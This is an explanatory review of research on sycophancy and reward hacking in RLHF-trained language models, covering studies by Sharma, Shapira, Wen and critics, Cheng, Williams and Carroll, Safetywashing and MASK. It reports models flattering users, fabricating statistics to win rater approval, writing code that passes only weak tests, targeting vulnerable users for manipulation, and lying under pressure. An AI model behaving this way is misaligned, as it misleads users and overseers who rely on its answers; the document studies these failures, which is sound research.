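In two of the three datasets, the preference for agreement was larger when the user had the facts right. The exception, Chatbot Arena, is probably the closest to OpenAI's thumbs data, since its voters judge replies to their own messages. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) conjecture that collecting feedback this way makes reward models more sycophantic, because people who hold a false belief tend to favour replies that agree with it. Community Alignment, whose annotators came from five countries, shows that human feedback doesn't have to reward flattery.

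Sharma and colleagues also examined the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. They used it to select the best of up to 32 replies, then repeated the selection after adding a short exchange in which the user asks for truthful answers. Selecting with the unmodified reward model consistently produced more sycophantic replies. This is close to a controlled reward comparison, since the candidate replies were the same and only the scoring changed. But selecting with the unmodified reward model made two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured less common than no selection did. A reward can therefore reduce sycophancy compared with the starting model and still be worse than an available alternative. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, two kinds of sycophancy increased.

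### How training amplifies a bias

Shapira and colleagues worked out how a modest bias among raters can become a large change in a policy. Their analysis assumes that training finds the exact optimum of the usual objective, reward minus a penalty $\beta$ for drift. Consider a prompt in which the user states something false, and let $p$ be the probability that the starting model agrees. After training, the probability $p'$ satisfies

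$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{m_{\text{agree}}}{m_{\text{correct}}},$$

where $m_{\text{agree}}$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the starting model's agreeing answers, and $m_{\text{correct}}$ is the same average over the answers that correct the user.

If raters choose the agreeing answer 73% of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula gives it a lead of one point. With $\beta = 1$, a model that agreed with the false claim 30% of the time would then agree 54% of the time. Halving the drift penalty $\beta$ raises this to 76%. A model that agreed only 1% of the time would rise to just 2.7% with $\beta = 1$, so a policy that rarely agrees with false claims before training has some protection. The exponential also gives extra weight to the highest scores, so under strong optimization a few very well-written flattering answers can matter more than the average one.

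Shapira and colleagues measured how often real reward models have this bias. For each of many prompts containing a user's mistake, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with three public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of prompts. With best-of-N sampling, sycophancy rose with N on those prompts and fell on the rest. The 30–40% figure may partly reflect style, because the instructions that produced agreement also produced a more encouraging tone.

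Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran the more direct test. They picked 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make an LLM judge favour sycophantic replies. For each value they trained two copies of Llama 3.2 3B, one with a judge told to prioritise the value and one with a judge told to prioritise its opposite. Claude Opus wrote the grading instructions from a request that never mentioned sycophancy, but its instructions for social harmony still rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

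After 1,000 training steps, the first group agreed inappropriately with 39.9% of test messages and the second group with 36.9%. The difference was in the same direction for all 20 values and had grown steadily from 0.3 points at step 10. Each pair of runs differed only in the reward, and the test measured behavior, so this is much better evidence about a reward's effect than the GPT-4o case. But the effect was small. A run with a neutral judge scored 37.9%, so most of the inappropriate agreement did not come from the chosen values. The researchers had also selected these values to produce an effect. When they picked 20 values at random, some raised sycophancy and others lowered it.

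### How people rate flattering models

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot for eight turns.

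The people who got sycophantic replies trusted the model more and were keener to use it again. In the 2025 preprint, which covers two of the experiments, they rated response quality 9% higher in both. In the live chats, the difference was 0.46 points on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.66). They were also about 25% more convinced that they had been right, and about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. A reward based on their ratings would have favoured the chatbot that gave them worse advice.

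Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared approval with benchmark scores. They tested GPT-5.4-mini with a system prompt that put accuracy first, with no system prompt, and with prompts that asked for mild or extreme sycophancy. MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning. The next column covers TruthfulQA, with a simulated user repeatedly challenging the model's answers. The last column shows how often the model absolved both parties when each told their side of the same dispute.

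| System prompt | MMLU-Pro | TruthfulQA under pressure | Absolved both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 53.0% | 81.9% | 19.4% |
| None | 54.3% | 59.6% | 24.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 53.6% | 44.7% | 40.7% |
| Extremely sycophantic | 53.6% | 8.7% | 62.7% |

The capability scores are almost identical, so readers could not tell from them that one version abandoned nearly every correct answer under pressure. They could not tell from the user ratings either. When 200 people discussed policy questions with the four versions, they rated the accuracy-first version 3.66 out of 5 for respect and the extremely sycophantic one 4.47. They also found the accuracy-first version less satisfying than the other three. Their ratings of the ordinary model and the two sycophantic versions did not differ significantly.

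Participants may have disliked the accurate model's tone more than its disagreement, and Naveed and Fain can't separate the two. They also measured accuracy and approval on different tasks. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), people rated neutral or affirming replies above both critical and openly sycophantic ones. Approval might therefore help detect open sycophancy, but it is a poor check on a model that is only slightly too agreeable.

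### Telling agreement from ignorance

A model may repeat a user's mistake out of sycophancy, or because it would have made the same mistake anyway. Researchers distinguish the two by asking the same question with and without the user's view. Sharma and colleagues added sentences such as "I think the answer is [incorrect answer], but I'm really not sure". In other tests, they challenged a correct answer with "Are you sure?", or asked for comments on a poem with and without the claim that the user had written it.

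A model that answers 80 of 100 questions correctly when asked neutrally, but only 60 when the user suggests a wrong answer, is far more sycophantic than one that gets 50 and 48. The second model makes more mistakes in both conditions, but the user's suggestion lowers its score by only 2 correct answers, compared with 20 for the first. In Sharma and colleagues' experiments, a tentative wrong suggestion reduced accuracy by up to 27% (for Llama 2).

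The neutral question is easy to forget when reading results. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, trained five models on friendlier rewrites of ordinary chatbot replies. Scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics barely changed, except for one small model. When users stated false beliefs, the warm models made 11 percentage points more errors than the originals. But they also made about 7 points more errors on the plain questions, so only about 4 points can be put down to the users' beliefs. Two models trained on cold rewrites of the same conversations did about as well as the originals or better, so the cause was probably the warmth and not the extra training. (The version published in *Nature* in 2026 has a more cautious title, saying that such training "can" reduce accuracy.)

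Paired questions have some weaknesses. A user's opinion is sometimes good evidence, so a model that moves slightly towards it isn't necessarily being sycophantic. A model's answers also vary between attempts, so some would change even without the user's opinion. And much of what went wrong with GPT-4o, such as encouraging anger or rash decisions, can't be checked against a correct answer. Presenting each side of a dispute separately, as in the last column of the table above, avoids the need for one, because a model that tells each party they were right and the other was wrong has contradicted itself.

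Sharma and colleagues had published their sycophancy tests 18 months before the GPT-4o update. After the rollback, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process, and that problems such as deception or a bad personality could now block a release even when A/B tests looked good.

OpenAI also suspected that memory can make sycophancy worse, and researchers at Meta have since tested this. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared how 14 models from five companies responded with and without a one-paragraph profile of the user placed before the message. The profile raised inappropriate agreement in every model, by 7 points on average, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A profile of a different person made little difference. Since the user's message was the same each time, a lack of knowledge on the models' part can't explain the increase.

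## Human approval and correct answers

Approval from users may have helped to make GPT-4o sycophantic, and approval from paid raters was the main evidence for InstructGPT and Anthropic's first assistant. Most of the prompts had no answer key, so nobody could tell how many of the approved answers were wrong. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used tasks with answer keys in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. After RLHF, people approved more of the policy's answers, although hardly any more of them were correct.

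Other researchers took this result as evidence of what ordinary RLHF does. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), for instance, calls it a "powerful, real-world demonstration". But in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found faults in the training code that weaken the result considerably.

### Three rewards and four measures

Wen and colleagues distinguish three rewards. The true reward, $R^*$, is what the developer wants, which in these tasks is a correct answer. The human reward, $R^{\text{human}}$, is the verdict of a person with limited time. The training reward, $R^{\text{train}}$, is a cheap automatic substitute for that verdict, and the policy learns to raise it. If confident but wrong arguments persuade people, they may also persuade a reward model trained on those people's judgements. A policy could then use such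 arguments to raise both $R^{\text{train}}$ and $R^{\text{human}}$ without raising $R^*$. Wen and colleagues call this "U-Sophistry", short for "unintended sophistry".

To look for it, the researchers compared each policy before and after RLHF on four measures:

- Correctness is the share of answers with $R^* = 1$.
- Approval is the share with $R^{\text{human}} = 1$.
- The error rate is the share on which $R^{\text{human}}$ and $R^*$ disagree.
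- The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that people accept as correct. It covers only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after RLHF, so that the comparison uses the same questions.

### The experiment

The reading questions came from the QuALITY dataset (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021). Each is about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens, or 4,000 words. The policy had to choose between the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, and argue for its choice. The programming problems came from the APPS benchmark, where problems have 34 tests on average and a program counts as correct only if it passes all of them.

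Wen and colleagues used small models as policies, Llama 2 7B for reading and DeepSeek-Coder 7B for programming. They trained both on demonstrations and then with PPO. For reading, they tried two reward models, a general one trained on about 39,000 preferences from Chatbot Arena and a task-specific one trained on about 8,500 human judgements of arguments about QuALITY questions.

The programming task had no learned reward model. A program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem, defined as those the starting model's programs passed most often. The researchers chose this rule because raters in a pilot study mostly wrote a couple of simple tests. The rule's verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with the raters' verdicts, while the raters' correlation with one another was 0.63. The rule therefore imitates a hurried programmer fairly well, but the programming result is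 only indirect evidence about reward models.

The raters were probably better than those behind a typical preference dataset. They judged 250 items per task. For reading, 35 people hired through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per item and could consult the passage. For programming, 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes per item and could run their own tests. Both groups didn't know which model had produced an answer, never judged the same problem twice, and earned more for correct verdicts. After a training phase, the researchers had dropped 10 of the original 45 readers and 10 of the original 20 programmers for low accuracy, carelessness or cheating.

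### Where the extra approval went

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Error rate | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three, which makes it possible to work out roughly where the new approvals went. Approving one more wrong answer raises both approval and the error rate, while approving one more correct answer raises approval and lowers the error rate. So, with correctness fixed,

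$$\Delta_{\text{wrong}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\Delta_{\text{approval}} + \Delta_{\text{error}}), \qquad \Delta_{\text{correct}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\Delta_{\text{approval}} - \Delta_{\text{error}}).$$

With the general reward model, human approval rose by 9.4 points, 8.4 of which came from approvals of wrong answers. In programming, practically all of the gain came from wrong answers. The task-specific reward model did worse, raising approvals of wrong answers by 10.8 points and lowering approvals of correct ones by 4.8. A developer who looked only at approval would have recorded all three results as improvements.

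The false-positive rates are based on about 100 wrong answers per comparison, so by a rough calculation each rise has a margin of error of 13 points either way, and the low end of each range is still above zero. The error rate rose for 71% to 90% of individual raters, depending on the setting, so a few gullible raters don't explain the increase. Reduced effort doesn't explain it either, since the readers used their full three minutes both times, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

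On one reading question, about open-access publishing, the trained model supported the wrong answer with invented statistics, and the rater cited them as the reason for agreeing. In programming, one of the trained model's programs passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The starting model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests but failed the rater's first test. The trained model's incorrect programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the raters relied more on their own tests.

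### Stories cut to a tenth of their length

Chandna and colleagues, who had meant to build on this work, ran the published code for the reading task with the general reward model and also found that reward rose while accuracy slipped. But each of their trained policies gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The published starting model already chose B for 88.5% of questions. A policy that almost always gives the same letter isn't choosing answers by their content, and with two options it will be right about half the time whatever it learns.

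They traced this to the policy's input. The code cut each story off after fewer than 500 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. GPT-4o judged that the shortened text was not enough to answer 86% to 88% of the questions, so the policy could only guess on most of them. GPT-4o was a reasonable judge of this because it picked the correct answer at least 92% of the time when given the full story.

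The reward models had even less information. During PPO, both received the question, the two answers and the policy's argument, but none of the story. The task-specific one had also trained without it. They could judge whether a quotation was accurate or an answer correct only by how plausible it sounded. The policy could not find the right answer, and its reward was a poor measure of whether it had, so almost the only way left to score higher was to learn to write more convincing arguments.

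The code for the programming experiment had a milder version of the flaw. It cut off the problem description in 30% to 35% of cases and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs that are harder for people to read. The critics did not rerun this experiment, but they would be somewhat surprised if the flaw explained most of the result.

### One setting, rerun

The researchers reran the reading task with the general reward model, this time giving the full story to both the policy and the reward model. This required replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 8B, which can process much longer texts. They also had the policy reason before answering instead of after, and rewrote the reward model's instructions. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original policy's accuracy had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

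That is strong evidence that the missing text caused the lack of progress in the original. In another run, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and instructions but cut the stories again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain came from the full story.

The same run, though, weakens their conclusion that the missing text caused all of the reward hacking, which they define here as reward rising while accuracy falls. The text was missing in this run too, but accuracy didn't fall. The change of model or of instructions must have been enough to stop the decline, and they didn't test which. The original decline was also tiny, from 52% to 50% on two-option questions, where guessing would score about 50%.

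The larger gap is that they did not repeat the human study, because their budget barely covered the training runs (each took eight high-end processors about three days). Higher accuracy doesn't show that people became better at spotting the remaining errors. Suppose, for illustration, that raters accept 47% of wrong answers before training and 70% afterwards, as in the original, while accuracy rises from 49% to 72%. Wrong answers that win approval would fall from 24% of all answers to 20%. Users would be misled less often, yet the remaining mistakes would be harder to catch. Nobody has measured which of these changes happens when the policy can read the story.

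### The original authors' reply

The original authors answered that the flaws in the reward were deliberate, meant to simulate flawed supervision, and that they had neither rewarded deception explicitly nor trained the model on examples of it. They added that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs, and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts. They defended hiding the story from the reward model on the grounds that real raters often lack the time to check a long source, and that earlier experiments had also withheld the story from the judges.

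They have a point that training on a flawed reward, as every developer who uses a reward model does, is not the same as intending to train a model to deceive. But Wen and colleagues had presented their set-up as "a standard RLHF pipeline" and contrasted it with earlier studies that used rewards designed to be hacked. Few developers would knowingly train a model on questions it can't answer, with a reward that can't be used to identify the correct answer.

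The earlier experiments are also a poor precedent. In the best-known one, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), the judges could not read the story, but they could see which quotations a program had verified, and in some versions they could question the model. People with no help were right 60% of the time, those with a single AI adviser 78%, and those who watched two models argue opposite sides 88%. The reward models in the disputed study had no such help and had less information than that study's own raters, who could at least skim the passage.

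An appendix table in the paper lists the reward model's inputs without any passage, so the critics' claim that the paper never mentions the missing information is debatable. But the table also leaves the passage out of the policy's inputs, although the policy received the start of the story, so most readers would have assumed the table was abbreviated.

### What survives

The critics don't dispute that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. Carroll had himself helped to demonstrate it in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024), which trained models on simulated user ratings and reliably produced manipulation and deception. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else. The critics question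 how strongly the same incentive operates when the feedback comes from paid annotators, as in standard RLHF.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar result. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses earned the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. In a test called Marketplace, the model also made more unverified claims and used more empty rhetoric, weasel words and paltering (misleading people with true statements). The paper compares the model before and after training, so it doesn't show what a different reward would have done.

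The programming result also holds, with reservations. It relies on the APPS tests to determine which programs are correct, and *HardTestGen* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that 60% of the programs that pass those tests are wrong. This matters less for false positives, because a program that fails a valid test is wrong however weak the other tests are. But some programs counted as correct probably weren't, and a rater who rejected one would have been marked as mistaken. The error rates of 31.3% and 45.7% may therefore be too high.

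Whatever made the arguments persuasive, people who had the passage in front of them still accepted about two thirds or more of the wrong ones.

### Raters short of time

Even before RLHF, these raters misjudged 41% to 43% of the starting model's answers to the reading questions; random guessing would misjudge 50%. Three minutes is enough to read perhaps a fifth of a typical passage. Pang and colleagues found that with 45 seconds per question, most readers got about half of the questions wrong. Without a time limit, the majority answer of three readers was right 93.5% of the time. On such a task, approval depends heavily on how an answer looks to someone who hasn't checked it.

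A rise in rater error does not by itself show that a policy has learned to mislead, because error can also rise when the policy is not rewarded for persuasion. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model on school mathematics and rewarded it only for correct final answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible. Contractors with 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging them. Adding a reward for convincing a much smaller model kept the solutions readable, but made the model less accurate than rewarding correctness alone.

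Weak raters are a problem for training as well as testing. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) simulated unreliable supervision with small models that often make mistakes. When both the demonstrations and the comparisons were unreliable, DPO added little or nothing to what the model had learned from the demonstrations, but it did help when the comparisons always favoured the correct answer. Using the unreliable comparisons to replace bad demonstrations worked better than training on the comparisons directly, and this also held with human raters working under time limits.

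### Persuasion as a skill

This kind of study is valuable because the answer key lets researchers distinguish approval of correct answers from approval of wrong ones. Anyone who uses human ratings as evidence for a new reward model could include some questions with known answers and report how often raters accepted wrong answers.

But correctness measures capability, and the false-positive rate partly measures the raters. Neither shows what the policy was disposed to do. Wen and colleagues report that the model tended to fabricate evidence both before and after training. Before training, its fabrications were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and some of its arguments began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After training, its arguments were consistent. Training seems more likely to have improved how the model wrote arguments than to have made it newly willing to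 invent things, though the paper doesn't include a count of fabrications that would settle this.

They also came close to a controlled comparison of rewards by training with the true reward instead of the imitation of a rater. Correctness rose, and false positives increased much less than with the imitated rater. In programming, the raters' confidence became better calibrated, which is encouraging. In reading, the policy was not rewarded for explaining its answers well, and its weak explanations led many raters to choose "unsure", which counted as disapproval. Part of its low false-positive rate therefore came from being unconvincing, much as the weakest phone agents avoided harm by failing to act.

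Another of their experiments used a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. A similar probe had been almost perfect at detecting when a deliberately sabotaged model was writing flawed code, but on the RLHF-trained model it did little better than chance. The researchers conclude that unintended sophistry may differ in nature from the deliberate kind, so a method that detects one may not detect the other. The probe may also have failed because the RLHF-trained model wasn't knowingly deceiving anyone. For most of the reading questions, at least, the model had no way to know that its answer was wrong. Testing whether a reward had made it less honest would require letting it read the whole story and then giving it an honesty test like MASK.

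## How closely alignment scores track capability

Tests described as measuring truthfulness, ethics or safety often give higher scores to models that simply know more. Researchers can find out which tests do this by running them on many models of different ability and comparing the rankings with those from tests of mathematics and general knowledge. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) did this with dozens of models in *Safetywashing*, their term for presenting a capability gain as a safety gain, whether or not anyone intends to mislead. If the rankings nearly match, a higher score on the alignment test is poor evidence that a new reward model changed a policy's behavior.

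### From a table of scores to one number

The method starts with a table in which each row is a model and each column is one of 12 capability tests, including MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K and MATH (mathematics) and MedQA (medicine). Ren and colleagues made one table for 26 chat models and another for 27 base models, which have had no training as assistants. They rescaled every column to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 so that tests with widely spread scores wouldn't dominate.

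They then looked for the set of weights that spreads the models' weighted totals as widely as possible, given that the squares of the weights add up to 1. Statisticians call this the first principal component. If $B_{ij}$ is model $i$'s rescaled score on test $j$ and $w_j$ is the weight of that test, the model's capability score is

$$c_i = \sum_{j=1}^{12} B_{ij}\, w_j.$$

With equal weights, a model one standard deviation above average on every test would score about 3.5. Llama 3 70B scored 4.58, Llama 3 8B scored 1.10, and Qwen 1.5 0.5B scored −7.56. This single score accounts for 70.8% of the variation in the chat models' test results, so models that do well on one capability test usually do well on the others.

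Finally, Ren and colleagues gave the same models a range of safety tests, scored so that higher always means safer. For each test they computed the Spearman correlation with the capability score, which is 100% if the two rankings are identical and −100% if one is the reverse of the other. As a check, they also computed the correlation with the amount of computation used in training, which they could find or estimate for 21 of the 26 chat models.

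| Test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral judgements | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| TruthfulQA (multiple choice) | Avoids common myths | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| MT-Bench | An LLM judge rates the answers highly | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | The public votes for the answers | 62.1% | 61.5% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% | 34.2% |
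| CrowS-Pairs | Doesn't favour stereotyped sentences | 28.5% | 2.8% |
| BBQ (ambiguous questions) | Doesn't fill gaps with stereotypes | −37.3% | −17.5% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful choices in text adventures | −49.9% | −31.6% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't echo the user's preferred answer | −66.8% | −66.8% |

### Preference tests as capability tests

Ren and colleagues compare these figures with the correlations between the capability tests themselves, which average 67.5%. MT-Bench's correlation is above that average and Chatbot Arena's is a little below it. The researchers conclude that tests of alignment with human preferences largely measure capability.

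The comparison is slightly biased against the preference tests. The capability score pools 12 tests, which makes it less noisy than any one of them, so a test related to capability will correlate more strongly with the score than with another single test. It is fairer to compare the preference tests with a typical capability test's correlation with the pooled score. That correlation is about 84%, the square root of 0.708, since the score accounts for 70.8% of the variation. MT-Bench is close to this, but Chatbot Arena is well below it, so Arena votes probably reflect something besides capability, which could be style as easily as conduct. The figures are also imprecise. With 26 models, the 95% interval for Chatbot Arena's correlation runs from roughly 31% to 81%.

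The ethics results are more useful for judging a reward model. ETHICS tests whether a model can tell which actions people consider wrong, and capable models are good at this. MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure what models do, and more capable models did worse on both. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of moral knowledge are more likely to measure capability than tests of propensity, but warn against relying on this distinction without measuring the correlation with capability each time.

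"Safetywashing" counts any correlation below 40% as low, including negative ones. But the sycophancy score's correlation with capability is −66.8%, which is strong. The score depends on capability, or on something that comes with it, about as much as Chatbot Arena does, but in the opposite direction. The MACHIAVELLI scores hardly varied between models, so the models' ranking on that benchmark may rest on very small differences.

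A small change in how a property is measured can also change how closely its score tracks capability. Calibration is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. It had a correlation of only 20.1% with accuracy on MMLU when measured as the typical gap between confidence and accuracy. The correlation was 95.5% when calibration was measured by the Brier score, which averages the squared error of the model's probabilities, because that score also improves when a model gets more answers right. On BBQ, a set of bias questions, scores on the ambiguous questions had a correlation of −37.3% with capability, while scores on the versions that supply the missing facts had a correlation of 76.8%. BBQ's designers included the second kind as a reading-comprehension control, but Google DeepMind has reported it as a safety result.

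### What a correlation across models leaves out

These models differ in size, data, developer and release date, so a correlation across them may not hold when one developer changes one reward.

InstructGPT's alignment scores and capability did not always change together. Adding pretraining text to its training improved its reading comprehension but barely changed how much contractors preferred its answers. An instruction to decline when unsure raised its truth score on the written-answer version of TruthfulQA without adding any knowledge. Ren and colleagues make the same point about calibration, writing that the Brier score may be a fair way to compare two calibration methods on a single model but is highly misleading across models.

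A high correlation between alignment scores and capability is a reason to suspect a test, but it doesn't rule the test out. The companies with the most capable models may also do the most safety training, and newer models may benefit from both. In that case, even a perfect test of honesty would correlate with capability.

A low correlation is weaker evidence still. A test that scored models by coin toss would have a correlation of about zero with capability and would measure nothing. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation doesn't establish a benchmark's quality, and noise makes the problem worse. If a test's true correlation with capability is 80%, but only a quarter of the variation in its scores is real and the rest is chance, the observed correlation will be

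$$0.80 \times \sqrt{0.25} = 0.40.$$

Researchers could therefore mistake an unreliable capability test for a test of something else. To rule this out, they can run the test twice and check that the models rank in the same order both times.

### Comparing a score with its prediction

A more useful way to apply the correlation is to ask whether a policy's score is higher than its capability would predict. In this invented example, a researcher has given a truthfulness test to 20 released models, and the straight line that fits them best is

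$$\text{predicted score} = 50 + 4c,$$

where $c$ is the capability score. The researcher then trains three policies from one starting model, one with the old reward and two with new rewards, C and D.

| Policy | Capability score | Predicted | Actual | Actual minus predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old reward | 0.5 | 52 | 51 | −1 |
| Reward C | 3.0 | 62 | 61 | −1 |
| Reward D | 0.5 | 52 | 57 | +5 |

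Reward C gained 10 points over the old reward and D gained 6, so C would win on a leaderboard. But C's policy also became more capable, and the line predicts all 10 of its points. D's policy has the same capability as before and is 6 points further above the line. With $s$ for the actual score and $b$ for the slope of the line, the adjusted gain is

$$(s_{\text{new}} - s_{\text{old}}) - b\,(c_{\text{new}} - c_{\text{old}}).$$

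$b$ is negative on tests where more capable models usually do worse, such as sycophancy tests. If $b$ were −2, a policy that gained 2.5 points of capability while its sycophancy score stayed the same would have an adjusted gain of 5.

The weak point is the estimate of $b$, because it comes from comparing different companies' models. If extra capability in this model raised the truthfulness score by only 2 points per unit, C's adjusted gain would be 5 instead of 0, almost as large as D's. A better estimate would come from training the same starting model on, say, more mathematics and measuring how much its truthfulness score changes.

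Adjustment can also subtract too much. In the first invented example, Reward B raised accuracy purely through honesty. If the capability score included that accuracy test, the adjustment would remove some of the honesty gain as if it were capability. A positive remainder could also come from anything the line leaves out, including more frequent refusals. An adjusted score is therefore good for spotting a gain that capability explains, but less good for establishing what explains the rest.

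### The argument against "alignment" research

Ren and colleagues go further and question whether alignment makes sense as a research aim. They first argue that the goal is too broad. People prefer competent answers, so training a model to satisfy preferences makes it smarter, and satisfying all of our preferences would take general intelligence. They add that in practice, developers reduce human values to preferences about tasks such as summarising and writing code, which is closer to serving business customers. They also argue that some preferences aren't worth satisfying. People choose things they regret the next day, their stated preferences depend on the wording of the question, and nobody can compute what they would want if fully informed.

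The paper also gives the arguments in favour. A system that pursues only part of what people want may push everything else to an extreme. A model's skills might carry over to new situations when its goals don't. A model's capability is also different from how easily people can direct it.

Ren and colleagues call the arguments on both sides dubious and use the correlations to settle the question. They say many distinctions between alignment and capability are "distinctions without a difference", because MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena track capability. A companion post, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, reports that about half of the benchmarks they examined were highly correlated with capability, and advises researchers to work on safety problems that scale doesn't solve.

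This is a strong argument against using those two tests as evidence of alignment, but a weak one against alignment as a goal. A popularity ranking of chatbots mostly rewards skill, which is a poor reason to conclude that honesty and good faith are the same thing as skill. The paper itself acknowledges that current alignment benchmarks fail to capture any dangerous edge cases that persist as models improve.

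The conclusion also depends on how the paper sorts its tests. It classifies sycophancy under machine ethics, though most people who work on alignment would call a sycophantic model misaligned. If sycophancy had been in the alignment group, the paper could hardly have concluded that alignment improves with capability.

MT-Bench scores had a correlation of 64.2% with capability even among base models, which haven't been trained as assistants. This matters because chat models have all had some kind of assistant training, so the correlation among them can't show what scale would do alone. Some of the best base models also scored higher than many of the chat models.

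There is also a practical objection to working only on problems that scale doesn't solve. A correlation shows the direction of a trend but not where it will end up. A failure could become rarer with every generation of models and still be too common in one that people trust with their money or medical records.

### MASK: separating what a model believes from what it says

Ren led a second project, the MASK benchmark, published with colleagues in 2025. The test's design addresses the problem, so it needs less statistical adjustment. MASK has 1,500 examples, 500 of them kept private to detect models that have trained on the questions. Each example has four parts: a proposition, the correct answer, a prompt that gives the model a reason to lie, and neutral questions about the same fact.

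One proposition is that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). The model answers three neutral prompts about this, plus two indirect questions if the proposition is yes-or-no. If the answers agree, they count as the model's belief $B$. Separately, the model receives the pressure prompt, such as a request for a press statement or a grant proposal that would benefit from a false figure. An LLM judge identifies which version of the proposition each reply commits to, and a program compares them. If the statement $S$ made under pressure differs from $B$, the model lied. If $B$ differs from the truth, the model was inaccurate, which is a separate score. A model that repeats a myth it believes is therefore inaccurate but honest.

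Across 27 models, training compute had a correlation of 87.3% with accuracy and −59.9% with the honesty score. Models trained with more compute tended to know more but also to lie more.

The honesty score is 100% minus the rate of lying, so a model also gets credit when it dodges the question or has no consistent belief, as is often true of small models. The last column below excludes both cases by giving lies as a share of the examples in which the model was either clearly honest or clearly lying.

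| Model | Accuracy | Honest | Lied | Lies as a share of clear cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 20.8% | 15.9% | 15.4% | 49% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 66.0% | 23.2% | 49.2% | 68% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 23.0% | 13.9% | 13.1% | 49% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.6% | 24.7% | 44.9% | 65% |
| Grok 2 | 72.5% | 14.2% | 63.0% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 78.6% | 21.8% | 44.5% | 67% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82.2% | 47.6% | 26.6% | 36% |

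The smallest Qwen model has an honesty score of 84.6%, although it was clearly honest in only 15.9% of cases. When Ren and colleagues removed the examples on which a model had no belief, the negative correlation weakened. It disappeared in a stricter version that ran each pressure prompt ten times and counted a model as lying if it lied even once. The data are therefore good evidence that scale didn't make these models more honest, and weaker evidence that it made them lie more.

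Some of the extra lying may come from better instruction-following. MASK's pressure prompts include requests to write disinformation and to continue a draft containing falsehoods, and a more capable model is better at doing what a request implies. InstructGPT was more offensive than GPT-3 when told to be offensive, perhaps for the same reason.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o are a better comparison because their accuracy differs by less than 4 points. GPT-4o lied in 44.5% of cases and Claude in 26.6%, a gap that knowledge can't explain. Ren and colleagues also found that the honesty score responds to changes that add no knowledge. Adding a line before the prompt that told Llama 2 7B to be honest raised its score by 12.2 points, and editing its internal representations raised it by 6.6. To detect the effect of a reward, a test must be able to measure a change in behavior within one model.

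The researchers labeled 150 examples themselves and agreed with the automatic pipeline on 86.4% of them, so a difference of two or three points between policies could come from labeling errors. They also took GPT-4o out of its role and asked about its earlier replies. Its answers matched the pipeline's labels 83.6% of the time, which is reassuring, but they tested only that model. They selected prompts that had already drawn out a false statement, so the rates are much too high to describe ordinary use.

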